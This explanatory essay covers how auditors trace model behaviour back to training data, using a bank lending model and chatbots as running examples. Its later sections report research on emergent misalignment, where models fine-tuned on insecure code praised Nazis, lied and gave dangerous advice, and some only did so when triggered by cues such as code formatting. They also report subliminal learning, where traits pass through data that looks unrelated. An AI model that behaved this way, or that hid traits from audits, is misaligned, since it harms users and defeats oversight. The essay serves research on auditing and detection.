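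*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation with a method called SOURCE. The method divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as constant within each. The experiments used six checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different points in training. SOURCE then takes about six times as much computation as an influence function that uses the same approximation of the curvature. SOURCE suits models that developers train in stages. An auditor could ask, for example, what a document contributed during general training, before the bank trained the model further on its own records.

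MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates through the whole training run without these simplifications. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to systems that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, explains that the software saves storage by repeating the updates from the nearest earlier checkpoint whenever the calculation needs an intermediate state. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports using the same underlying technique on models of up to 2 billion parameters. Quirke and colleagues have since applied MAGIC to a 7-billion-parameter model, though only to a fine-tuning run on 130 million tokens in which they trained small add-on matrices instead of the whole model.

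Training a neural network involves chance, in the starting values and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom note that other methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. MAGIC instead fixes the starting values and the order, and estimates how one particular model would have turned out with different data. An applicant asking about her own refusal is asking about the particular model that scored her.

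This method takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, for every output that the auditor wants to explain. Explaining a small image classifier's output for one image took 15 minutes on a single processor, less than the alternatives needed, but explaining 1,000 decisions would take as much computation as several thousand training runs. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) run each backward calculation on a weighted mixture of many outputs, then estimate the scores for each output separately from a limited number of these mixtures. They tested this on a small image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

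These methods require the developer to save the checkpoints, the order of the examples and the random starting values before any dispute begins. Companies that publish a model usually release only the final version, so outsiders can trace only the fine-tuning they do themselves. MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training routines lack this property, so engineers must adjust them first.

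### Sharing out the credit

All the methods so far estimate the effect of removing one example while keeping the rest. This can mislead when examples overlap. If two documents contain the same fact, a chatbot may learn it from either, so removing just one has almost no effect and both seem unimportant.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging each example's effect over every possible subset of the data, including subsets that contain only one of the two documents. In the four-number example, suppose the prediction is 0 when there are no data. Adding the 10 first raises the prediction by 10. Adding it second raises the prediction by 3.33 on average, adding it third by 2.22 on average, and adding it last by 1.67. The Shapley value of the 10 is the average of these four figures, 4.31. Each 4 gets 0.64 and the 2 gets −0.58. Apart from rounding, the values add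 up to the whole prediction, 5.

This method divides credit for the result among the training examples. It is better suited to paying people for their data than to explaining a refusal. Quirke and colleagues note that an exact answer requires a model for every subset of the examples. Four examples have 16 subsets, and for 6,400 loans the number of subsets has 1,927 digits. In practice, researchers use a random selection of subsets. Liu and colleagues also list In-Run Data Shapley, which assigns the contributions within a single training run.

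An auditor can also train the lending model on thousands of random subsets of the loans, record the applicant's score each time, and then fit a second, simpler model that predicts the score from which loans were included. Datamodels, the best-known method of this type, gives each training example a weight and can quickly estimate the effect of removing any group of examples. If the original model trains in one second, 20,000 retrainings take less than six hours, but even a few dozen may be too expensive for a large language model.

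### Searching the text

For a chatbot, the simplest approach is to look for training documents that resemble its answer. BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s, scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Other search tools convert texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compare the lists. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data.

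Once someone has built an index, these searches are fast, and anybody can read and judge the results. But BM25 doesn't use the model, so it returns the same documents for the same answer whichever model wrote it. Bae and colleagues object that similarity has no connection to what the model would have produced without a document, and that it can't identify documents that made the output less likely. A match does show that the developer's data contained the text and that the model could have learned from it, which may be enough for a copyright owner who wants to know whether a developer used her article.

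| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Data and training code | Exact change for each example | One retraining per example | What would happen without this example? |
| Gradient similarity, TrackStar, K-FAC | Data and final model | Estimated change, or only a ranking | One to a few passes over the data | Which examples would matter if their weight changed slightly? |
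| SOURCE | Data and a few checkpoints | Estimated change, averaged over training orders | A K-FAC calculation for each checkpoint | What did this example contribute at this stage? |
| MAGIC | A complete, repeatable training run | Estimated change for this particular model | Three to five training runs per output | How would this very model have differed? |
| Shapley values | Models trained on many subsets | A share of the result for each example | 2ⁿ retrainings if exact | How should the credit be divided? |
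| Datamodels | Models trained on random subsets | A formula for the effect of any group | One retraining per subset | What would happen without this group? |
| Text search | The output and an index of the data | Matching documents | Building the index | Where do the data contain something similar? |

### What the lending auditor does with the list

The auditor should settle on the method and the output before she looks at any results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single family of methods may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the desired claim. With a three-parameter model she can avoid the problem by retraining without each loan. Suppose she does this for the applicant's score s and sorts the 6,400 results. These invented rows come from the two ends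 of the list:

| Old loan | Outcome on record | Change in s without it |
|---|---|---|
| Debts 52% of income, under a year in job, recession year | Defaulted | −0.0031 |
| The same details, different loan number | Defaulted | −0.0031 |
| Debts 47%, one year in job, recession year | Defaulted | −0.0029 |
| Debts 50%, one year in job, later year | Repaid | +0.0018 |

She starts with the paper files. The first two rows may be one loan that the bank entered twice. The third borrower may only have paid late. A random check of labels would probably miss these loans, so she uses the ranking to choose which ones to check.

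No single loan decided the case. The applicant's score is −0.5 and the 30% cut-off is about −0.85, a gap more than a hundred times the largest effect in the table. The auditor can approximate the joint effect of many loans by adding up their individual effects, as Quirke and colleagues do. If the effects of removing the 200 loans that count most heavily against the applicant add up to −0.4, her score without them would be about −0.9, a 29% chance of default, and the bank would lend.

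That calculation proves very little by itself, because anyone's predicted risk falls if an auditor deletes the defaults that raise it most. The list is more useful for suggesting hypotheses about the data. Suppose 75% of those 200 loans date from the recession, compared with 15% of all the bank's loans. The auditor can then remove every recession loan, including those that borrowers repaid, and train the model again. If the weight on years in the job shrinks towards zero and the applicant's risk drops below 30%, her refusal depended on how new employees fared in one bad period. The bank then has to justify using that period to judge her now. If her risk hardly changes, the auditor can discard the recession explanation.

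Sometimes thousands of ordinary loans each have a small effect on the decision. No short list of examples can then explain it, so an honest answer to the applicant describes the general pattern.

The list also covers only loans the model learned from. The 3,600 rejected applicants get no score, even though their absence may have shaped the model more than any loan in the table. The 30% cut-off and the definition of default get no score either, because they are not training examples. To find out what they contributed, an auditor has to change them and compare the results.

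## How reliable are these traces?

Nobody can check influence scores for a large language model by retraining it without each passage, so confidence in the scores has to come from experiments where researchers already know which training text a method should find.

### Removing a pattern and searching for it

Sindlinger and colleagues ran such an experiment with small language models. They picked a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one model on the full text and another on the same text without the sentences that contained it. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences had presumably taught it, so an influence method should rank them among the most influential.

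The training texts ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and the models used the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The researchers tested each model by comparing the probabilities it gave to a correct sentence and to an incorrect one that differed in a single respect. They ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The table shows how many of the top ten sentences contained the removed property for the best of three influence methods (gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC), and how the text search BM25 compared.

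| Removed property | Correct / incorrect sentence | Top ten with the property | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | At most 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | At most 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
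| Facts, openly licensed texts | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | At most 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | At most 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. The comparison on facts puts BM25 at a disadvantage because subtracting the incorrect sentence leaves only the answer, so a sentence that mentions only France scores about as well as one that mentions both Paris and France. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence only. Auditors would often have to do the same, because they rarely have a matching incorrect sentence. For the influence methods, using only the correct sentence made little difference on facts, questions and "there" sentences, but it was not enough for reflexives and words that need a negation.

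Of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia facts, 66% named only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and only 19% named both. Fragments without a finite verb, such as a dateline from Buenos Aires, made up 22%, overlapping with these groups. The researchers attribute the fragments to scaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

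The researchers interpret their results favourably. Most of the sentences that lacked a grammatical pattern still contained something related to it. For example, a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Sentences that name only Paris may make "Paris" a more likely answer in general. This is a plausible account of how language models learn, but the researchers did not test it for the grammatical patterns by retraining without the indirectly related sentences. The results also come from one training run per setting, on models far smaller than commercial ones. An auditor trying to trace a chatbot's false claim about someone with a list like the one for Wikipedia facts would find mainly sentences that mention the person but not the claim.

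### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The influence formula needs a Hessian that has an inverse, as well as a model at the lowest point of its loss. Suppose the bank's table contained the debt column twice by mistake. The lending model could put a weight of 4 on one copy and 0 on the other, or 2 on each, and make the same predictions. The loss is flat between these settings, so the Hessian has no inverse. Large networks have many directions in which the loss is flat. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that when training stops before the minimum, the Hessian can also be indefinite, meaning that the loss curves downwards in some directions. In both cases the formula is undefined.

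The usual fix is to replace the Hessian with a related matrix that has no negative curvature and add a small positive number λ, called damping, to its diagonal. In the earlier example with the numbers 2, 4, 4 and 10, the curvature is 1, so the estimated effect of removing the 10 changes from −1.25 to −1.25/(1 + λ), which is −1 when λ = 0.25. Damping scales every score by the same factor in a model with one parameter, but with many parameters it shrinks effects most along the flattest directions, which can change the ranking.

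In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues worked out what the repaired formula estimates. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes the answer. The calculation starts from the finished model and changes the weight of one example. The parameters may then move, but separate penalties discourage large changes in the parameters and in the predictions. The result is a slightly adjusted version of the existing model, which can differ from a model trained without the example. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes from this that researchers should separate the quantity they want from the approximation they use. For the bank, a K-FAC score might support the claim that giving one old loan less weight would shift the existing model in the applicant's favour. It would not show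 that the bank would have lent to her if it had never made that loan.

### A second training run can give a different list

SOURCE and MAGIC do not need a model to have reached a minimum of its training loss, but they still have to deal with randomness in training. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) write in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that traditional attribution methods fail to account for this randomness properly.

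Suppose a network's prediction for one applicant varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and including one old loan in the training data changes it by 0.1 points on average. An auditor would need 3,200 runs with the loan and 3,200 without it to measure that effect with a standard error of 0.05 points. The three-parameter lending model avoids this problem because its loss has one lowest point, which every complete run reaches. For networks, Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose predicting how the data affect the whole distribution of outputs across runs. Their theory offers some support for influence functions, because it derives them without assuming that the loss has a simple bowl shape.

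In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested how well MAGIC's scores predict the effects of removing training data. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on equal parts web text and artificial arithmetic, and scored the training data in blocks of 512 tokens. Then they removed sets of blocks, retrained the models, and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

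The quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% a step over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps. This compounded to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth kept the scores finite, but their correlation with retraining was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, too low to distinguish from chance. When the researchers attributed only 100 steps of the larger model's training at a time, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

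Even the accurate rankings applied only to the run that produced them. When the researchers changed the random seed (the number that fixes a run's chance elements), the batch size or the optimiser and scored the same blocks again, the new rankings had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old ones. But patterns by type of data were stable, with worked examples and simple sums such as 88 × 2 = 176 always overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

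The bank can still use a ranking that holds for only one model to answer an applicant whom that model scored. But if another shuffle of the same loans would put different borrowers at the top, the ranking depends heavily on chance, and the bank should not use it to judge which loans are generally harmful.

Part of the error is easier to fix. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that existing trajectory methods often assume plain gradient descent, while most modern models train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step for each parameter. They derived a version that follows AdamW and compared its scores with the effect of leaving an example out of one training step. For GPT-2, the correlation rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate (which sets the size of the training steps).

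The corrected method still struggled in other settings. At the highest learning rate tested, it reached only 0.28 for a Llama model with a billion parameters and 0.09 for a small image network. Errors also build up over the training steps after the example appears. An auditor therefore can't infer much about a method's accuracy on a particular system from a good published result. Deng and colleagues offer a way to estimate the error from the original run, without retraining. Their estimate had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error.

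### Examples that act together

Adding up scores for single examples can misestimate a group's effect. If an auditor removes both 4s from the numbers 2, 4, 4 and 10, the mean rises from 5 to 6. The influence formula gives 0.25 for each 4, or 0.5 together, which is half the true change. The gap is small when a group makes up a tiny share of the evidence on a question. The 200 loans that counted most heavily against the applicant are about 3% of the bank's dataset, but they may include most of the defaults by new employees. If so, the sum of their scores could be far off.

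### When searching the text works better

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* compared BM25 with TrackStar on 5,415 facts, using an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million web passages from its training. BM25's top ten results included a passage supporting the fact for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But when the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for BM25's. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised this probability by only 0.52%, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%.

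BM25 is therefore better at finding passages that state a fact, while TrackStar is better at finding passages that influence the model. The extra training step favours TrackStar somewhat, because the step and TrackStar both rely on the finished model's gradients. The step also measures what the model gains from seeing a passage again, which may differ from what it would have lacked had it never seen the passage.

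Results from small tests may not hold for larger collections. On a scale where 1 means that a supporting sentence always comes first, TRAK, an older gradient method, scored 0.401 when choosing among a few hundred sentences but 0.001 when choosing among 19.6 million. TrackStar made some strange choices. For the fact that Cadillac originated in Detroit, its top passage advertised a podcast about the film *Happy Gilmore*. But its lists could help with checking errors. When the model completed a sentence about Ricky Gervais's job with "actor", the answer was marked wrong because the answer key had "comedian", but the top passage described him as both.

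Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to rank 5 million training documents for two models from Cohere. In the top 500 documents, they found answers to 55% of the factual questions for the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% for the 35-billion-parameter model, which was asked more obscure questions. For mathematical questions the figures were 7.4% and zero, although answers to some of the steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million. The top documents for these questions often showed how to solve that type of problem, for example with code for calculating the slope of a line.

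Such a document can influence an answer without containing it, so an auditor can't accept or dismiss a trace based only on whether the words match. Ruis and colleagues also acknowledge that their 5 million documents are only a sample, and that the models might rely on rare documents outside it. They consider this unlikely, but describe their results as evidence rather than proof.

### Choosing the method that suits the claim

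*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. Each method used gradients, the model's internal values, the meaning of the text as measured by a separate model, or only shared words. The researchers tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that used the same kind of information. When the kinds differed, only pairs of word-based and meaning-based methods exceeded 65%. Gradient-based and meaning-based rankings had almost no correlation. The researchers conclude that the methods capture different notions of influence, so two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

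This lets an interested party choose the method that favors its case. In a copyright dispute, a writer could use text search to show that the training data contain her article and that it closely matches a chatbot's answer. The developer could reply with an influence ranking that places general passages about the same people far above her article. Both results could be accurate, because text search shows what the data contain and the ranking estimates what influences the model. A court could have both sides fix the method in advance, as the lending auditor should, and disclose every ranking they produce. They would also have to agree on settings such as the damping and the sample of training text, because either can change the ranking.

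### Tracing a trait instead of a sentence

An influence score for a chatbot's reply depends on every word in the reply, including words unrelated to the behaviour under investigation. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a model that recommended a weapon to someone who wanted revenge and added remarks about identity checks and speech laws. When the researchers sorted the training data into topics, a standard influence function gave the highest scores to topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food.

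Their alternative uses a direction v in the model's internal values that represents a trait, such as "evil". The output φ in the influence formula becomes v · a, which measures how strongly the internal values a for the test input point in that direction. The rest of the calculation stays the same. For the revenge reply, the top topics became slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories, and crime, and their influence came mainly from the harmful part of the training data.

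The researchers tested the method by removing data and retraining. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets that were each half harmless examples and half harmful ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Another language model rated how "evil" or sycophantic (given to flattery) the resulting models were. In every dataset, filtering by Concept Influence changed these ratings more effectively than filtering by standard influence functions. Training on the whole insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on only a small set of top-ranked examples gave a score roughly ten times as high.

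Results on real conversations were less clear. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations in OpenAssistant, a public collection, raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. The researchers then kept only the examples ranked as safest. Concept Influence did slightly worse than standard influence functions when they kept a very small share of the data, though the difference was within the margin of error, and better when they kept more than 10%. A shortcut that skips gradients and measures only how far the model's internal values for each example point towards "evil" beat both methods. With 5% of the data, it matched the full collection's score of 67 for following instructions, kept the evil score at 0.8, and ran about 20 times faster. However, the shortcut sometimes failed completely when the harmful data were mistakes in maths problems,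 which have little obvious connection to evil.

All these versions require an auditor to name the trait in advance and find a direction that represents it. A poor direction would produce a precise ranking for the wrong trait. Choosing the direction also gives anyone with a stake in the result one more setting they could adjust in their favor. A trait may also come from many examples that look harmless individually, so a short list of top examples might not reveal it.

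### From a lead to a cause

As with the recession loans, an auditor can use a trace to choose which group of examples to remove before retraining. For a neural network, she has to retrain several times under the original conditions and compare the results with those from removing the same amount of data at random. Lee and colleagues did this, starting from a point when their larger model had just begun to solve arithmetic problems. After further training, the model solved 148 of 200 test problems with random blocks of data removed, 126 without the simple sums, and none without the worked examples. This is strong evidence that the model needed the worked examples, but they had the same layout as the test, so it may have needed the layout as much as the arithmetic.

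Such a test is often practical when a company fine-tunes a model on a modest dataset, but rarely for the general training of a large model. Without the test, the ranking is only a lead for further investigation. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that treating it as more than that could result in unfair payments to creators or unwarranted blame.

If a model's behaviour changes when a group of documents is removed from its training data, that is evidence that the model depended on the group under those training conditions. It does not show which document was responsible, or that the documents were false or unlawful. If the behaviour does not change, the documents may still have influenced the model, because other text may teach the same thing. In the Wikipedia experiment, the full model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the text reasonably supported. The model trained without the relevant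 sentences lacked only 261 of those 660. It may have learned the rest from sentences the filter missed or inferred them from related text, so the removed sentences could still have taught those facts to the first model.

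## What does a model learn that inspecting its data does not reveal?

Tracing starts from a behaviour that someone has already noticed. Before release, an auditor usually has to predict from the data how the model will behave. This can fail even when the dataset is complete and honestly documented. The examples may fit several rules, or training on a narrow subject may change behaviour elsewhere. Data can also carry a trait that no reader can see, and some systems produce their own data as they learn.

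### When several rules fit the same records

Suppose the bank's table has two yes-or-no columns: whether the borrower has a permanent contract (x₁) and whether she has her salary account at the bank (x₂). In the old loans the two columns always agree. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that borrowers with a 1 in both columns always repaid and borrowers with a 0 in both never did. The model predicts repayment as

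w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The model predicts w₁ + w₂ for the first group, which is correct whenever the weights sum to 1, and 0 for the second group whatever the weights are. As with the duplicated debt column, many settings therefore fit the loans perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2). Test loans from the same records can't distinguish these settings, because the columns agree there too.

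A new applicant has a permanent contract but banks elsewhere. The prediction for her is w₁, so these four models give 1, 0, 0.5 and 3. The old loans contain no evidence about which prediction is right.

Training still produces one pair of weights. Since x₁ equals x₂ in every example, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Starting values of (0, 0) lead to (0.5, 0.5), while (0.8, 0) leads to (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 0.8) leads to (0.1, 0.9). Her result therefore depends on starting values that nobody chose for a reason. Influence scores don't help explain it, because removing any one loan and retraining from the same start gives the same weights, so the auditor would find that every loan has zero effect on her prediction.

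Nearly identical features are harder for an auditor to notice than two identical columns in a table. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on test data from the same source. In one example, they built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants almost always occur together, which makes them nearly identical as features, so each model used a different selection of variants to represent these clusters. The models scored about the same on British test data, but their scores varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, so the best model on British data was not reliably among the best elsewhere.

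Chance in training can also change what a model learns. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, the classifiers averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The researchers also studied language models that differed only in their seeds, measuring how closely each model's gender associations for jobs followed the real share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although the models did about equally well on the task itself. An auditor checking for discrimination could pass one of these models and fail another that came from the same data and code.

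*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) studies classifiers that are equally accurate but make conflicting predictions about individuals. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) describes two measures of this conflict. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if a single model of nearly equal accuracy replaced the best one. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one such model. Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants and two other models that are as accurate as its best one. The first corrects 25 of the best model's errors and makes 25 new ones, so it decides 50 cases differently. The second does the same for 50 different people. Discrepancy is then 5% and ambiguity 10%. The bank can't claim that accuracy required its decisions about those 100 people, because an equally accurate model would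 have decided each case differently.

An auditor can retrain the model several times and count the people who receive conflicting predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) recommends reporting such counts more widely, since developers who see many conflicting risk scores might reconsider using the model. A few retrainings give only a lower bound on the number of people affected, because other models that perform about equally well may disagree about other people.

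The auditor can also run stress tests, which check behaviour that an ordinary test score does not show. She might score the model on each group separately, use data from a new source, or change one detail of an input. For the lending model, testing one invented applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 reveals the rule. To learn whether the rule is *right*, the bank needs repayment records from real people with those values. Stress tests also cover only the differences that somebody thought to test, and often use few cases. When D'Amour and colleagues tested a skin-condition classifier by skin type, one type had only 109 images, too few for a reliable result.

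### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Training a chatbot on harmful examples about one subject can make it behave harmfully on others. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and follows up a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests paired with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers contained no warning. Afterwards the model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. An auditor reading the dataset would have found the security flaws but nothing about Nazis or medicine.

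Training on a comparison dataset of secure code did not have this effect. In the original tests, training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes did not have it either, which suggests that the context mattered as well as the code.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the well-known misalignment rate of 20% comes from eight questions that the original team chose after seeing the answers, because those answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models with two random seeds each. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. Other teams have produced the effect with other data, including medical, financial and extreme-sports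 advice, according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026).

This kind of misalignment is also hard to measure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in response length explained most of the apparent recovery when a few harmless examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers. It also notes that researchers still disagree about why narrow data have such broad effects. The phenomenon is real in some large models, but nobody can yet reliably predict from a dataset whether it will occur.

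A developer can reduce the risk of misalignment by stopping training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy of each model every five steps and looked for the last copy without a statistically significant loss of alignment. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, this copy had learned at least 90% of the coding task. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. Stopping early does not guarantee alignment, however. Under adversarial prompts, the early copy of one large model behaved much like the fully trained one.

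Other remedies can hide the problem from standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the researchers instructed the model to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a person bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a person bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

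These results give the auditor a practical reason to read the data, even though the data don't predict the behaviour. She can find cues to include in her tests, such as code formatting or fish, but only if she recognises them. She should also compare the model with one fine-tuned on similar but harmless data, since almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal values before fine-tuning could help to predict which questions would later produce misaligned answers. They describe this as a potential signal, so it is not yet a substitute for testing the finished model.

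### When the data look unrelated to the trait

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that may show no sign of it. A reader of the insecure-code dataset, by contrast, can at least see that something is wrong. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A researcher instructs one language model, the teacher, to love cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researcher fine-tunes a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats. The student can then be much more likely than before to name cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues tried to detect the trait in the data, partly by asking other language models to look for it, but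 none of their methods succeeded, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026).

The effect depended on teacher and student sharing a starting model. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives the mathematics. Let Δ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the untrained student's by roughly JΔ, where J lists how strongly the output depends on each parameter. A training step that shrinks this difference moves the student in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether this direction agrees with Δ, take their dot product:

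ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so a small enough step moves the student towards the teacher or at right angles to it, whatever the input is about. Suppose there are two parameters, a love of cats corresponds to Δ = (1, 0), and the output for some number has J = (2, 1). Then JΔ = 2 and the student moves in the direction (4, 2). The cat parameter rises, although the student was trained only on numbers. If the student had started from a different model, the same parameter might have nothing to do with cats.

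In practice the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained small add-on matrices, a common shortcut called LoRA, but not when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions given before a conversation. One model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe raised preferences for some animals to nearly 100% in a version of the same model.

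The title of Nief and colleagues' paper is still too strong if it means that only add-on matrices can transmit traits. Madl trained whole models and found that traits transferred, although in most of these experiments the student learned from the teacher's full set of word probabilities instead of just the words the teacher chose.

Madl also tested which audits can detect a trait before and after the student's training. The results depend on which part of the network carries the trait.

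| What carries the trait | Check before training | Check after training |
|---|---|---|
| Internal weights of a small digit-recognition network | Predicted transfer well (rank correlation 0.95) | Not the focus of the test |
| Relations between words in a language model's output layer | No reliable check | Found the favoured word (AUC of at least 0.996), which an edit could then suppress |
| Internal weights of a language model, for a habit such as flattery | Weak signal | Raised an alarm but could not identify or remove the habit |

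The check before training compares the direction of the student's first update with the teacher's direction, Δ. In the digit experiment, the student was trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on random noise, yet it learned to recognise digits. The closer its first update was to the teacher's direction, the better it recognised them.

For the language models, Madl gave the teacher a preference for one word and left that word out of the student's training. With ten brand names, the student's probability of producing the missing word still rose to 0.40 on average. The output layer stores a row of numbers for each word, and related words have similar rows, so a model that learns to favour "eight" and "nine" also comes to favour "seven". Separately trained models develop similar relations between words, so the preference passed even to students with a different starting model, an exception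 to the condition Cloud and colleagues found. The check before training was no better than chance in one model. In another, it correlated with transfer but did not measure the cause of the transfer, so an auditor could not rely on the check elsewhere.

After training, the auditor can compare the student with students of unbiased teachers and look for words that have become unusually likely. Separating the favoured word's row from those of its neighbours removed the preference and left the model's ordinary text predictions intact. This scan can't isolate a habit that involves no particular word. When the teacher agreed with users' false claims, the student picked up 63% of the effect even though Madl had removed words like "yes" and "right" from its training. That result rests on about 20 facts. The training prompts also still contained users' claims, so the data were more closely related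 to the trait than lists of numbers would be.

Attribution methods do not rely on the meaning of the data, so they are a natural candidate here despite their limited accuracy. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three of them on number lists, using three models and three animals for each. EK-FAC was the most consistent. For one model and dogs, the top-ranked tenth of tokens produced as strong a preference as the whole dataset. When EK-FAC ranked whole lists instead of tokens, however, its result was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine combinations, and the researchers found no consistent explanation for the failures. Another method, which usually worked better on tokens, identifies places where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. To use it, an auditor needs those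 other teachers and some idea of the trait.

The most dependable information may therefore be a record of which model generated the data, what instructions it was given, and whether the student shares its starting model. Such a record can't prove that a trait was transmitted, but an auditor can use it to identify which teacher to test. The teacher's behavior may openly show a trait that isn't visible in its number lists.

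### When the system generates its own experience

A number list exists before the student learns from it, so the developer can keep a copy for an auditor. In reinforcement learning, there may be no pre-existing dataset. The system acts, a reward function scores the results, and training makes higher-scoring actions more likely. The system's changed behaviour then affects which situations it meets next. Engineers can train a driving system this way in a simulator, where collisions hurt nobody. An auditor has to inspect the reward function, the simulator and the training logs instead of a table of examples.

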